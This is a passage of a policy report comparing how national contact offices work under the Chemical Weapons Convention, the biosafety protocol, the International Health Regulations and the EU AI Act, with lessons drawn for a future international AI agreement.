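The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers private factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make ballpoint ink or mustard gas. The convention puts chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, usually more than 200 tonnes a year, must also be declared.

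Britain's National Authority, which sits in the energy ministry, contacts about 350 organisations a year for this purpose, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The law obliges them to answer and to admit international inspectors. Companies and universities enter their figures in a secure database, and the office combines the figures and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague. Each year's figures are due within 90 days of the end of that year. Britain sent its 2024 figures on 18 March 2025, 13 days early.

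Much of the work concerns small amounts of chemicals. In 2025 only nine organisations reported Schedule 2 activities large enough for a separate declaration, and none did for Schedule 3. But 253 reported smaller amounts, which the office had to add up into national totals. It also issued licences for Schedule 1 chemicals to 11 organisations for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. Two of them are allowed to produce such chemicals.

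An office that only forwards firms' declarations will also forward their mistakes. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019) advises comparing declarations with information from other sources to find discrepancies before submitting them. If a trader declares imports of 20 tonnes and customs recorded 30, for instance, the office should ask about the other 10. It should also require plants to keep the records behind their declarations so that inspectors can use them.

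A national office can do this work only if firms have to answer it. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do. Each state must also extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad. Most countries need an act of parliament to do this.

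The United States was slow to pass a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first industry declarations were due in July 1997, but President Bill Clinton did not sign the law until October 1998. An executive order followed in June 1999, and the detailed rules came out at the end of that year after what the Arms Control Association calls "years of delay and bureaucratic wrangling". The law let the government require declarations from chemical companies and access to their sites, according to the Federal Register (1999). Breaking the inspection rules can cost a company up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998).

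For more than two years, inspectors visited commercial plants in other countries but not in the United States. "Everybody expects the United States to set the example," said José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general. According to a 1998 Arms Control Association article, several countries were reportedly resisting pressure to ratify faster because of the American delay. The law also weakened the treaty by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate had already insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis.

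### Inspectors and trade secrets

Chemical companies worried that inspectors might learn their recipes. In a 1993 background paper, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that some trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. The National Authority helps them prepare and is present during inspections.

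1. The OPCW announces a routine inspection, normally at least 48 hours ahead for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours ahead for a Schedule 3 plant.
2. The National Authority alerts the company, meets the inspectors at the airport and checks their equipment.
3. Its escorts go with them to the plant, where the manager explains the layout and safety rules.
4. The inspectors compare the plant and its records with the declaration. If a control panel would reveal a secret process, the company may ask to cover it, but it should offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.
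5. If the inspectors take a sample, they can set their instrument to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so it does not reveal the rest of the recipe.
6. Both sides discuss the preliminary findings before the inspectors leave, and the National Authority deals with any questions that remain.

Britain received five inspections in 2025, one of which included sampling at an organic chemicals plant, and none left any issue unresolved. The procedure depends on the escorts' skill, because an escort who doesn't understand the plant may hide too much, which looks suspicious, or too little.

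Many countries still lack the necessary laws. By July 2025, 118 of the 193 member states had reported full legal provisions for inspectors' access, up from 95 in 2013, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The number reporting full provisions for protecting confidential information rose from 94 to 127 over the same period. Many of the remaining states have no plant to inspect, so the gap matters less there, but some states with such plants have yet to report any of the extra laws the convention requires of them.

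### The 2003 Action Plan

By 2003 the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for six years, and four-fifths of its members had a National Authority, but only a third had laws that covered all the main requirements. The members responded that October with the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). States that lagged behind were to name a National Authority, set dates for passing the necessary laws, which had to include criminal penalties, and send the texts to the OPCW. The laws were due by November 2005. The plan set no penalty for missing the deadline and relied on technical help from the OPCW's staff and other governments.

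The results up to October 2005 come from OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). The table adds the latest figures from the 2025 overview.

| | October 2003 | October 2005 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 155 | 174 | 193 |
| With a National Authority | 126 | 147 | 192 |
| Reported some national law or measures | 94 | 105 | 166 |
| Laws covering all main requirements | 51 | 59 | 130 |

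The totals for 2003 and 2005 are hard to compare because new members joined in between. Among the 155 states that had joined by the time of the plan, the number with a National Authority rose from 126 to 140, or from 81 to 90 per cent. Of the 19 that joined later, seven had a National Authority by October 2005 and only one had reported a law.

Under the plan, the OPCW helped 107 states and visited or ran national courses for 65 of them. Its staff had proposed or commented on 36 draft laws by October 2003 and on 152 two years later. Yet the number of complete laws grew by only eight. A government can name an office in a letter, but a law needs experienced drafters, agreement between ministries and time in parliament. Elections and wars meant that work on some drafts had to start again.

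When the deadline passed, the members reaffirmed the duty in OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). Many of the drafts probably became law in the following years, since 107 states had complete laws by 2013. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 2005 figure of 59, because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. Under the new criteria, the total rose by only 23 over the next 12 years. It is impossible to know how many of these laws states would have passed without the plan, because it applied to every member.

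Somalia is now the only member of the Chemical Weapons Convention without a National Authority, but 62 states have an authority without a complete law to implement the convention. By 2005, the OPCW had concluded that naming a ministry as the focal point was generally not enough. Some of the offices were provisional and lacked the legal power to do everything the convention required of them.

The figures also depend on governments' own reports. The OPCW wrote to all members in March 2025, and only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied. Other states admitted that they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject, partly because ministries had not told the National Authority about changes. A coordinating office needs other ministries to keep it informed if it is to describe its country's position.

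Changes to the treaty also spread slowly. In June 2020 the convention's Schedule 1 gained new entries, including the type of nerve agent used in the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England. Five years later, 82 of the 193 members had put the changes into effect, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not done so or not told the OPCW. Some countries copy the schedules into their own statutes and have to amend those statutes each time the schedules change. Others refer directly to the treaty's list, and in some of these countries the change took effect automatically. If an AI agreement set technical thresholds, they would probably need revising far more often, so the choice between copying them into national law and referring to the treaty would matter more.

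Some states with something to declare also file late. Of the 90 that had filed figures for 2024 by March 2026, 69 met the deadline and 21 were late, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium was a day late and Kuwait almost a year. For 2025, 66 states with declarable activities filed on time. The OPCW asks members to warn it early of difficulties, but only three had done so.

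Inspectors can check a declaration, but their routine visits are to declared sites. A member state can demand a "challenge inspection" at very short notice of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW staff spent more than a decade questioning gaps in its original declaration. They never accepted it as complete while Bashar al-Assad was in power, although Syria had a National Authority throughout that time.

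### Biosafety: one office speaks, another decides

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000 and which took effect in 2003, covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Article 19 splits the national work, which the chemical convention leaves to one authority, between two roles. Each party names one national focal point for contact with the treaty secretariat, and one or more "competent national authorities", which carry out the protocol's administrative tasks and can act for the state in doing so. The same body may fill both roles. A government that names several authorities must tell the secretariat which kinds of organism each one handles.

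The division matters most when an exporter wants to send a modified plant to a country for planting for the first time. Suppose a seed company notifies the importing country's competent authority on 1 March 2027. The authority has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge the notification. It then assesses the risks and has until 26 November, 270 days after receiving the notification, to decide. Time spent waiting for more information from the company does not count towards the 270 days. The authority may approve the import with or without conditions, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline.

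An authority's failure to reply does not count as consent, so a slow or understaffed office can delay trade but cannot let an organism in by accident. Similarly, under the drug treaties, an exporting country may not release a shipment without an import certificate. A duty to warn others has no such safeguard, because other countries cannot tell whether a silent office has failed to pass on a warning or has nothing to report.

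Separating the roles helps when the decisions need different kinds of expertise. Japan divides the decisions among six ministries. The agriculture ministry deals with crops, the health ministry with medicines, and the finance ministry with modified yeast for brewing, because it oversees alcohol. No single office could easily judge all of these, but a focal point can direct foreign enquiries to the right ministry without much technical knowledge, and it leaves decisions on risk to scientists and regulators instead of diplomats. The EU AI Act's single point of contact has a similar role for several supervisors.

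The focal point also usually has no power over the authorities, so if the agriculture ministry approves a crop and tells nobody, the country's next report may omit it. To reduce this risk, the protocol requires governments to post their decisions and risk assessments in an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, but its compliance committee has repeatedly had to ask parties to fill in missing records.

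Responsibility for new products can also be unclear. A mosquito genetically modified to reduce malaria might concern the health, environment and agriculture ministries. If the government has divided responsibility by type of organism and overlooked insects, each ministry can reasonably believe that another is in charge.

Article 17 requires each party to publish another contact point for accidental releases that could cross a border, and many countries also have a separate focal point for the Clearing-House. A foreign official with an urgent question may therefore find four or more names on a country's page and have to work out which one to contact.

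Under the biosafety protocol, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments found it easier to name offices than to pass the laws those offices would apply. In 2001 the Global Environment Facility began paying countries to draft biosafety rules, and more than 120 took part. Yet in the national reports due in 2015, only about half of the parties said that their legal and administrative measures were fully in place.

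Even a complete set of national offices would have missed the genetically modified orange petunias that companies sold across borders for years. The companies apparently didn't know that the plants were modified, so they never sent the notification that the protocol relies on. Petunias do not naturally produce that shade of orange, but German researchers created an orange petunia in 1987 by adding a maize gene. About three decades later Teemu Teeri, a plant biologist in Helsinki, noticed orange petunias in planters outside the city's railway station, tested one and found foreign DNA. In 2017 Finnish authorities had eight varieties withdrawn from sale, and officials in other countries then found more. The flowers posed no known danger, but a riskier organism could have crossed borders in the same way.

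### Money, legal power and outside evidence

The three treaties make different choices about what a national office should receive from outside and what its government must supply.

| | Ozone units | Chemical weapons National Authorities | Biosafety offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Regular grants for developing countries | National budgets, with international training and drafting help | National budgets, with project grants |
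| Legal power | Import and export licences, usually with quotas | Power to demand data and site access, where national law grants it | Competent authorities approve or refuse imports; a separate focal point usually has no such power |
| Evidence from outside the government | Atmospheric measurements | International inspections, mostly of declared sites | No inspectors; laboratories can test products |

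Regular funding seems to matter most for poor countries with little at stake in a treaty. A small state with no chemical industry gains little from keeping a chemical weapons office active, whereas an ozone unit brings in a grant every year and loses it if it stops reporting. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many failures to comply come from a lack of capacity. Under an AI agreement, funding would matter less for the governments that host the largest AI companies, since they can afford an office. Poorer countries would need it more, mainly to have someone to receive a warning and act on it.

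Money cannot make up for a lack of legal power, as the United States showed in 1997. It had skilled officials and plenty of money, but it could not file its industry declarations on time because no law required companies to supply the figures. After 2003, two years of reminders and expert help produced more than 100 new draft laws, but only eight more countries had complete laws at the end. This suggests starting work on the law before a treaty takes effect.

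Evidence from outside the government is the hardest of the three to arrange, and none of these treaties obtained it by improving the national office. Scientists detected the CFC-11 because they were already measuring the air for their own research, and a biologist noticed the petunias by chance while walking past. Chemical inspections are more systematic but usually begin with the government's own list of sites. An AI model running on a company's private servers emits nothing that a foreign monitoring station could detect, so the evidence would have to come from sources such as the systems it attacks, records of chip sales or employees who report what they have seen.

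## The International Health Regulations from 2005 to 2026

The International Health Regulations explicitly allow WHO to use evidence from outside a government, such as a newspaper report or a message from a doctor, and to ask that government to respond within a day. WHO has twice commissioned researchers to question the staff of the national offices, so more is known about how these offices work than about most of those under other treaties.

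### From SARS to the 2005 rules

The present regulations are largely a response to severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a form of pneumonia that appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China had no duty to report it under the regulations then in force, which dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

WHO heard rumours of SARS before China reported it. A Canadian system that automatically searched the news found stories in November 2002 about an unusual flu outbreak in China. On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. China reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and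 Canada. Officials in Beijing kept understating the number of cases in the city until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists how many patients the army's hospitals were treating. SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it in July.

WHO's member states adopted new regulations in May 2005, which took effect on 15 June 2007. The regulations replaced the short list of diseases with a general test that also covers chemical and radioactive releases, and they created the National IHR Focal Point. By 2012 all but one of the states bound by the regulations had named a focal point, according to Hardiman's *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* (2012).

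Under Article 4 the office must be reachable at all times and carry information between WHO and the rest of the government, including hospitals, border posts and the people who track diseases. WHO must also be reachable at all times, and each of its six regional offices runs a contact point for the national offices. Governments must confirm their contact details every year. In 2017 WHO had round-the-clock details for 98 per cent of the focal points, but about a fifth of the officials mainly responsible for the work change each year, so the details soon go out of date.

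The state is responsible for judging how dangerous an outbreak is. Article 4 doesn't assign this duty to the focal point, but the state may give it to that office or to another department. If another department has it, the focal point may spend the most important days of an outbreak waiting for that department's conclusion.

### From a hospital ward to WHO

Suppose a hospital in a port city admits nine people with severe pneumonia on a Monday, and three die by Wednesday. The laboratory rules out ordinary flu and the usual bacteria, and the hospital alerts the health ministry. At 10 a.m. on Thursday, the ministry's experts apply the test in Annex 2 of the regulations.

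Four diseases need no test, because a state must report even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For certain others, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, the experts must always run the test. They must also run it for any other event that might concern other countries. The test consists of four questions, which the experts might answer like this:

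| Question | Answer on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Yes, a third of the patients have died |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes, nobody knows the cause |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Unclear, as staff are still tracing contacts |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? | Unclear |

Two yes answers are enough to require notification, even if the experts haven't identified the disease. The focal point must notify WHO by 10 a.m. on Friday and then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of control measures. If the experts had known too little to answer the questions, the state should still have kept WHO informed and consulted it.

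If the ministry puts off the assessment instead, the 24 hours don't begin. But a local newspaper might run the story on Friday, and WHO may use that report once it has tried to get the government to confirm it. At 9 a.m. on Saturday, the regional contact point sends the focal point a verification request describing the reports. By 9 a.m. on Sunday, the focal point must at least acknowledge the request, and it must send whatever public health information is available. The ministry cannot postpone this deadline by delaying its assessment, because the time runs from WHO's request. An office that closes for the weekend will miss the deadline.

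The regulations limit when WHO may share a government's own report. WHO may use the report to assess the event and offer help, but it generally may not pass it on to other governments until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease has crossed borders, or found that efforts to contain it are unlikely to succeed. WHO may also share the report if the movement of people or goods requires immediate international controls. A government that reports early may therefore gain some time before WHO shares its report, though it cannot be sure how much.

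WHO's Director-General decides whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", a formal alarm that allows WHO to recommend measures to every country. The Director-General consults the government first. If the two haven't agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General asks an expert committee for its views and then decides, so the government has no veto.

The system can work quickly. In April 2009 an American laboratory identified a new flu virus in one child in California on the 15th and in another on the 17th. The United States reported the cases to WHO on the 18th, and WHO declared an emergency a week later.

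### What the staff said in 2019

The most detailed evidence on the offices comes from a study that WHO commissioned shortly before COVID-19. Researchers held 25 interviews with focal point staff, then sent a questionnaire to the offices of all 196 states in October and November 2019. 105 offices completed it and another 16 answered part of it, a response rate of 62 per cent. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports the questionnaire results, and *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) draws on both the interviews and the questionnaire.

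Some 93 per cent of respondents said they were mostly or entirely familiar with their duties, and 96 per cent said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO. More than half (59 per cent) had worked in the office for at least five years.

The focal points had more trouble with the rest of the government. Health ministries housed 79 per cent of the offices. Only 55 per cent of respondents thought most or all relevant colleagues in other ministries knew how and when to involve the focal point. Nearly 10 per cent said they had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed, and more than 10 per cent had no procedures for communicating with other ministries in time.

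Getting clearance was a common obstacle. More than 35 per cent of respondents said that officials in other ministries had to approve a notification before it went to WHO. The real share may be higher, because another 15 per cent had never reported an event and did not say whether they would need approval. In the interviews, staff said that other ministries checked the accuracy of their documents and that other departments weighed the harm a notification might do to the country. Many of the officials who had to approve notifications were not familiar with the regulations.

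The questionnaire also asked what affected the office's ability to notify WHO on time:

| Factor | Respondents who said it had an effect |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO would use the information, such as passing it to other countries | 53% |
| Uncertainty about how to report an event | 53% |
| Concern about the confidentiality of reports | 45% |
| The office's lack of authority to notify | 41% |
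| Political challenges | 41% |
| Possible damage to the country's image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Possible damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance and detection | 31% |

These answers give some support to both the capacity view and the incentive view of compliance. Training can reduce uncertainty about how to report, and respondents rated WHO's regional workshops as the most useful help they received, but half of them had no plan for developing their staff. Fear of what will happen to a report once WHO has it was as common as uncertainty about how to report, and training does much less to reduce that fear. Fewer respondents mentioned money or staff than authority or politics.

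The Regulations require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an event is notifiable. About 69 per cent of respondents said that they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours. Another 28 per cent said that they usually took 48 to 72 hours, so by their own account more than a quarter of the offices were usually at least a day late.

Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. Some of their reasons were innocent, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, but one respondent wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that states were breaking the rules on purpose. This finding is weak evidence, because officials were answering about their own governments, and a minister who suppresses a report may never tell the focal point about the event.

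The figures are also self-reported, and staff may have given the answers they thought they ought to give, even though the survey was anonymous. The 75 offices that did not respond may be worse run than those that did. Just over 10 per cent of respondents, or about 12 offices, had no system to make themselves reachable at all times. If none of the 75 had one either, the total would be about 87 of 196 offices, or 44 per cent.

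WHO paid for the study, its officials commented on the questionnaire, its regional offices told governments to expect it, and one co-author worked in its secretariat for the regulations. This may have made respondents less critical of WHO. Of those who had reported an event, 70 per cent called WHO's support mostly or completely adequate. But respondents did say they worried about what WHO would do with their information.

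### An older survey and a telephone test

An earlier survey also found that focal points needed clearance. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 focal points in 2009 and 2010. Although 89 per cent thought the 24-hour limit reasonable, 40 per cent needed approval from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. The problem lasted, but the two figures cannot show whether it grew or shrank, because the later survey asked specifically about other ministries.

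Anema and colleagues also asked what data the offices had access to. Ninety-five per cent had access to data on new types of human influenza, but only 39 per cent had data on chemical contamination and 29 per cent on spills of radioactive material. The regulations cover all three. An office in a health ministry hears mostly from doctors, and an AI focal point in a digital ministry, for example, might similarly struggle to learn about an incident at a bank or a power company.

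WHO's Western Pacific office has tested its region's focal points almost every year since 2008 with an imaginary emergency. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) analysed 16 of these exercises in *Exercise Crystal*. On average, WHO could reach 99 per cent of the participants by email but only 64 per cent by telephone. In 2016 it reached eight of 28 by telephone. An email sent at 3 a.m. may sit unread until the office opens. Similarly, test messages to the nuclear accident contact points often go unconfirmed.

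On average, 80 per cent of participants notified WHO of the imaginary event. The share mostly rose over time, but in 2024, when the scenario was an outbreak of an insect-borne virus, only 20 of 35 participants notified WHO. An average of 73 per cent contacted other parts of their government, but this fell to 52 per cent in 2023, when the scenario involved radiation. These averages exclude the roughly one-fifth of invited countries that did not take part, and countries do not risk losing tourism revenue when they report an event in a drill.

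### Ebola in West Africa

Much of the delay in reporting an outbreak can arise outside the national focal point, as it did in the West African Ebola epidemic. The epidemic began in a village in Guinea in December 2013. Local health workers noticed the deaths in January, but the first investigators suspected a disease like cholera. The health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified illness on 13 March 2014, and WHO's African office began following the outbreak the same day. A laboratory in France identified the virus about a week later, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

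For nearly all of the first three months of the outbreak, the ministry did not know that the disease was Ebola. Rural clinics lacked the training and laboratories to recognise it, and no one had expected it in Guinea. A better focal point in the capital could have done little about this, since it would have had no information to send to WHO. WHO learned of the outbreak soon after the ministry raised the alarm.

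WHO itself caused the next long delay by not declaring an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days after its announcement. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had already called the epidemic out of control in June. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior WHO officials worried a declaration could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. By the time the epidemic ended in 2016, more than 11,000 people had died.

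According to Packer and colleagues, the committee that reviewed the regulations after Ebola found that many focal points around the world lacked the authority, capacity, training and resources for urgent communication, and that senior officials often knew little about them. According to WHO's summary, the committee recommended staffing the offices with experienced people senior enough to reach top officials in the health ministry and elsewhere. These findings fairly describe the system's general weakness, but they do not explain much of what went wrong in Guinea.

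### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in the Chinese city of Wuhan circulated internal notices about cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked online. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a statement on the commission's website and from ProMED, an email service that collects disease reports. China's focal point had not notified WHO. WHO asked the government for verification on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, about a day after the deadline.

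That day is the part of the delay that a focal point might have caused. Even here, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff were slow or were waiting for permission. Other decisions took longer and clearly came from above:

- On 3 January China's National Health Commission, the country's health ministry, ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without approval. Chinese scientists had already worked out the virus's genome, which other countries needed in order to develop tests. The public first saw it on 11 January, when a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released it without permission.
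- The government did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading from person to person, although doctors in Wuhan had seen signs of this earlier.
- Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television on 27 January that a local government could disclose information only after it had authorisation.

A better-staffed focal point would not have changed these decisions, because it could not overrule its own ministry. WHO's right to use unofficial sources probably helped more, because it let WHO ask about the outbreak within a day of the first public reports, without waiting for a notification.

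The channel did work for passing the warning from WHO to the rest of the world. WHO posted information for every focal point on 5 January. Its expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments had received the alarm but waited to see what would happen.

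The committee that reviewed the regulations after COVID-19 nevertheless thought the offices needed more power. In January 2021 its chair told WHO's Executive Board that the offices' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification", and that some countries might need new laws to fix this. The claim is consistent with the survey. The case of China supports the narrower point that an office needs authority as well as staff, and that any authority its government grants is unlikely to be enough if the government's leaders decide to withhold information.

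### The price of reporting

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports within days. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the country reported it to WHO on the 24th. Britain announced a halt to flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed travel restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in sequencing genomes. Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it, although the restrictions applied to South Africa and nearby countries.

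Other governments notice such cases, and an example with invented numbers shows how they might reason. Suppose a government expects that reporting an outbreak will lead to bans that cost it $200 million. If it stays silent, it sees a 30 per cent chance that the disease will spread and become known, which would cost it $500 million, partly because nobody would trust its figures afterwards. The expected cost of silence is 0.3 × $500 million = $150 million, so silence looks cheaper.

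If journalists, laboratories and neighbouring countries raise the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, silence costs $250 million on average and reporting becomes the better choice. WHO's right to use unofficial sources can therefore change a government's behaviour even when WHO hears nothing. Milder bans would also encourage reporting. If reporting cost only $100 million, it would be cheaper than silence even with a 30 per cent chance of discovery. This calculation leaves out the harm to other countries. Preventing that harm is the reason for having the regulations, but ministers may give it little weight.

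WHO can do little about the bans. Its recommendations are not binding, and Article 43 of the regulations lets governments go further if they can give scientific reasons. After the Ebola emergency began, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states introduced travel bans or other measures that it had not called for, according to the panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015. None faced a penalty under the regulations.

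The fourth question in Annex 2 counts the risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason to notify, so the same risk that discourages a government from reporting also strengthens its duty to report. In the survey of staff who handle the reports, conducted in 2009 and 2010, 28 per cent were concerned that telling WHO early might attract unnecessary media attention, and 18 per cent that it might lead to unnecessary restrictions, though 42 per cent had none of the listed concerns. A government with an AI incident to report might similarly worry that foreign customers would stop buying from the company responsible.

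### Why governments added a second body

In January 2022 WHO's Executive Board urged member states to consider amending the regulations, while separate talks began on a new pandemic treaty (Berman 2024). Governments submitted more than 300 proposals. They adopted a much shorter set of amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's World Health Assembly.

One of these changes requires every state to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the country carries out the regulations. The focal point keeps its existing role, which was so narrow that governments thought a second one necessary. The regulations also oblige a state to maintain laboratories, disease surveillance, staff at ports and airports, and emergency plans, and the ministries of transport, agriculture, finance and the interior control much of this. The review committee on COVID-19 pointed out that coordinating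 this work, including joint risk assessment, lay outside the focal point's mandate.

In many countries the focal point could not have taken on the work anyway. An official who runs a message desk in the health ministry cannot easily tell the transport ministry to improve its checks at airports. Goddard and colleagues write that an authority was recommended partly because focal points struggled to deal directly with other agencies and to prompt senior health officials to make decisions.

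The National IHR Authority may not solve the problem of clearance. Under the amended Article 4, states must take measures to put the two roles into practice, "including, as appropriate", changes to their laws. The article doesn't let the focal point notify WHO without a minister's approval, and the authority has power over other ministries only if national law grants it. If a country places the authority above the focal point, the authority could become another office that has to approve the focal point's messages. Goddard and colleagues advise governments to write down which body does what and to test the arrangement.

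The amendments did less about speed. In 2022 the United States proposed that states be required to assess an event within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the information. The time allowed before the 24-hour notification period begins is otherwise open-ended, and the final text sets no limit on it. Governments also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency, though they added the "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above an international emergency.

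Two other changes are small but useful. Under the 2005 text, a state "may" keep WHO informed about an event that it cannot yet assess, and WHO "may" share what it knows about a serious risk when a government refuses its help. Both now "should" do so, though this is not a strict duty. Article 43 changed very little. The Director-General can now help governments discuss a disputed travel ban but still cannot lift it, so a state that reports an event faces about the same risk of travel bans as before.

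### Who rejected the amendments

Amendments to the regulations bind every state that does not object in time, which is unusual in international law. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gave most governments until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments it announced or make reservations to them. Those amendments took effect on 19 September 2025.

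Eleven states rejected the amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because they needed their parliaments' approval first, and they were expected to withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections, mostly about sovereignty.

In a press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions worldwide. It also warned that they would bind the United States unless it rejected them, even though it was leaving WHO. The first claim was wrong, because the amended regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and keep each state's right to make its own health laws.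 The second was a reasonable reading of the procedure.

Three more states, Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, were on a slower timetable because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines. Unless they objected by March 2026, the changes were due to take effect for them in September 2026. This is why WHO's *International Health Regulations* says that the amended text applies to 182 of 196 states. Palestine joined in December 2025 as the 197th.

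Focal points can mostly manage these differences because their basic tasks are the same under the old and new texts. A German official and a French one can still exchange a warning in the usual way. But the amendments do not require a government that has rejected them to name a National IHR Authority, and it is unclear what a "pandemic emergency" would mean for a state that has not accepted the term.

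### National IHR Authorities in 2026

A government can meet the new requirement with very little effort because one body may hold both roles. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, Australia could designate an existing agency without changing any law. This may be enough for a country whose health officials already work well with other ministries. Elsewhere, the ministry that houses the focal point might only gain a second title and, like many chemical weapons authorities, may lack a complete law to support it.

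The amendments also created a committee of all the participating states to help them carry out the regulations. It was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference cover where governments place the bodies required by Article 4 and which legal instruments give them power, according to Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*. The two, who work with the campaign group Third World Network, argue that the drafts would weaken states' control over the process and WHO's staff. The committee can compare national arrangements and spread good ideas, but it is not a compliance body and cannot punish a government whose national authority exists only on paper.

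It could do more if it had better figures on how the offices perform in real events. In a 2026 statement to the World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for more information on verification requests that governments had not dealt with within 24 hours and the reasons for the delays. WHO knows when it sends each request and when the reply arrives, so these figures would not depend on staff reporting on themselves. A breakdown by country would also show which offices repeatedly miss the deadline.

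## European AI law and its contact authorities, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is the first binding law on AI that requires states to name national contact offices. Because it is EU law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take governments that ignore it to court. Most member states still missed the deadline for naming their offices. The first AI treaty, drawn up by the Council of Europe, requires less and is not yet in force.

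### The offices that Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the Act requires each member state to designate at least two authorities. They deal mainly with "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or controls part of a medical device.

The notifying authority works before a system goes on sale. It approves and monitors the independent bodies that test systems, but does no testing itself, and it tells the Commission and the other member states which bodies it has approved (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). The market surveillance authority takes over once a system is in use. It can demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines.

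Many countries have several market surveillance authorities, and each country must choose one of them as its single point of contact. This office is the main contact for the public, the Commission and other member states. Pinto (2025) writes in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that the Act mentions the office only four times and never defines its tasks. Governments have had to define these themselves. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), for example, describes its contact point on its *Single Point of Contact* page as the only one for the Commission and for other countries' contact points. An earlier version of the page listed tasks that would apply only until the government or parliament decided otherwise.

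The contact point is a full national authority with a market surveillance authority's powers over companies, but the Act gives it no power over the country's other supervisors. Like any coordinating office, it cannot compel a financial regulator to answer its questions.

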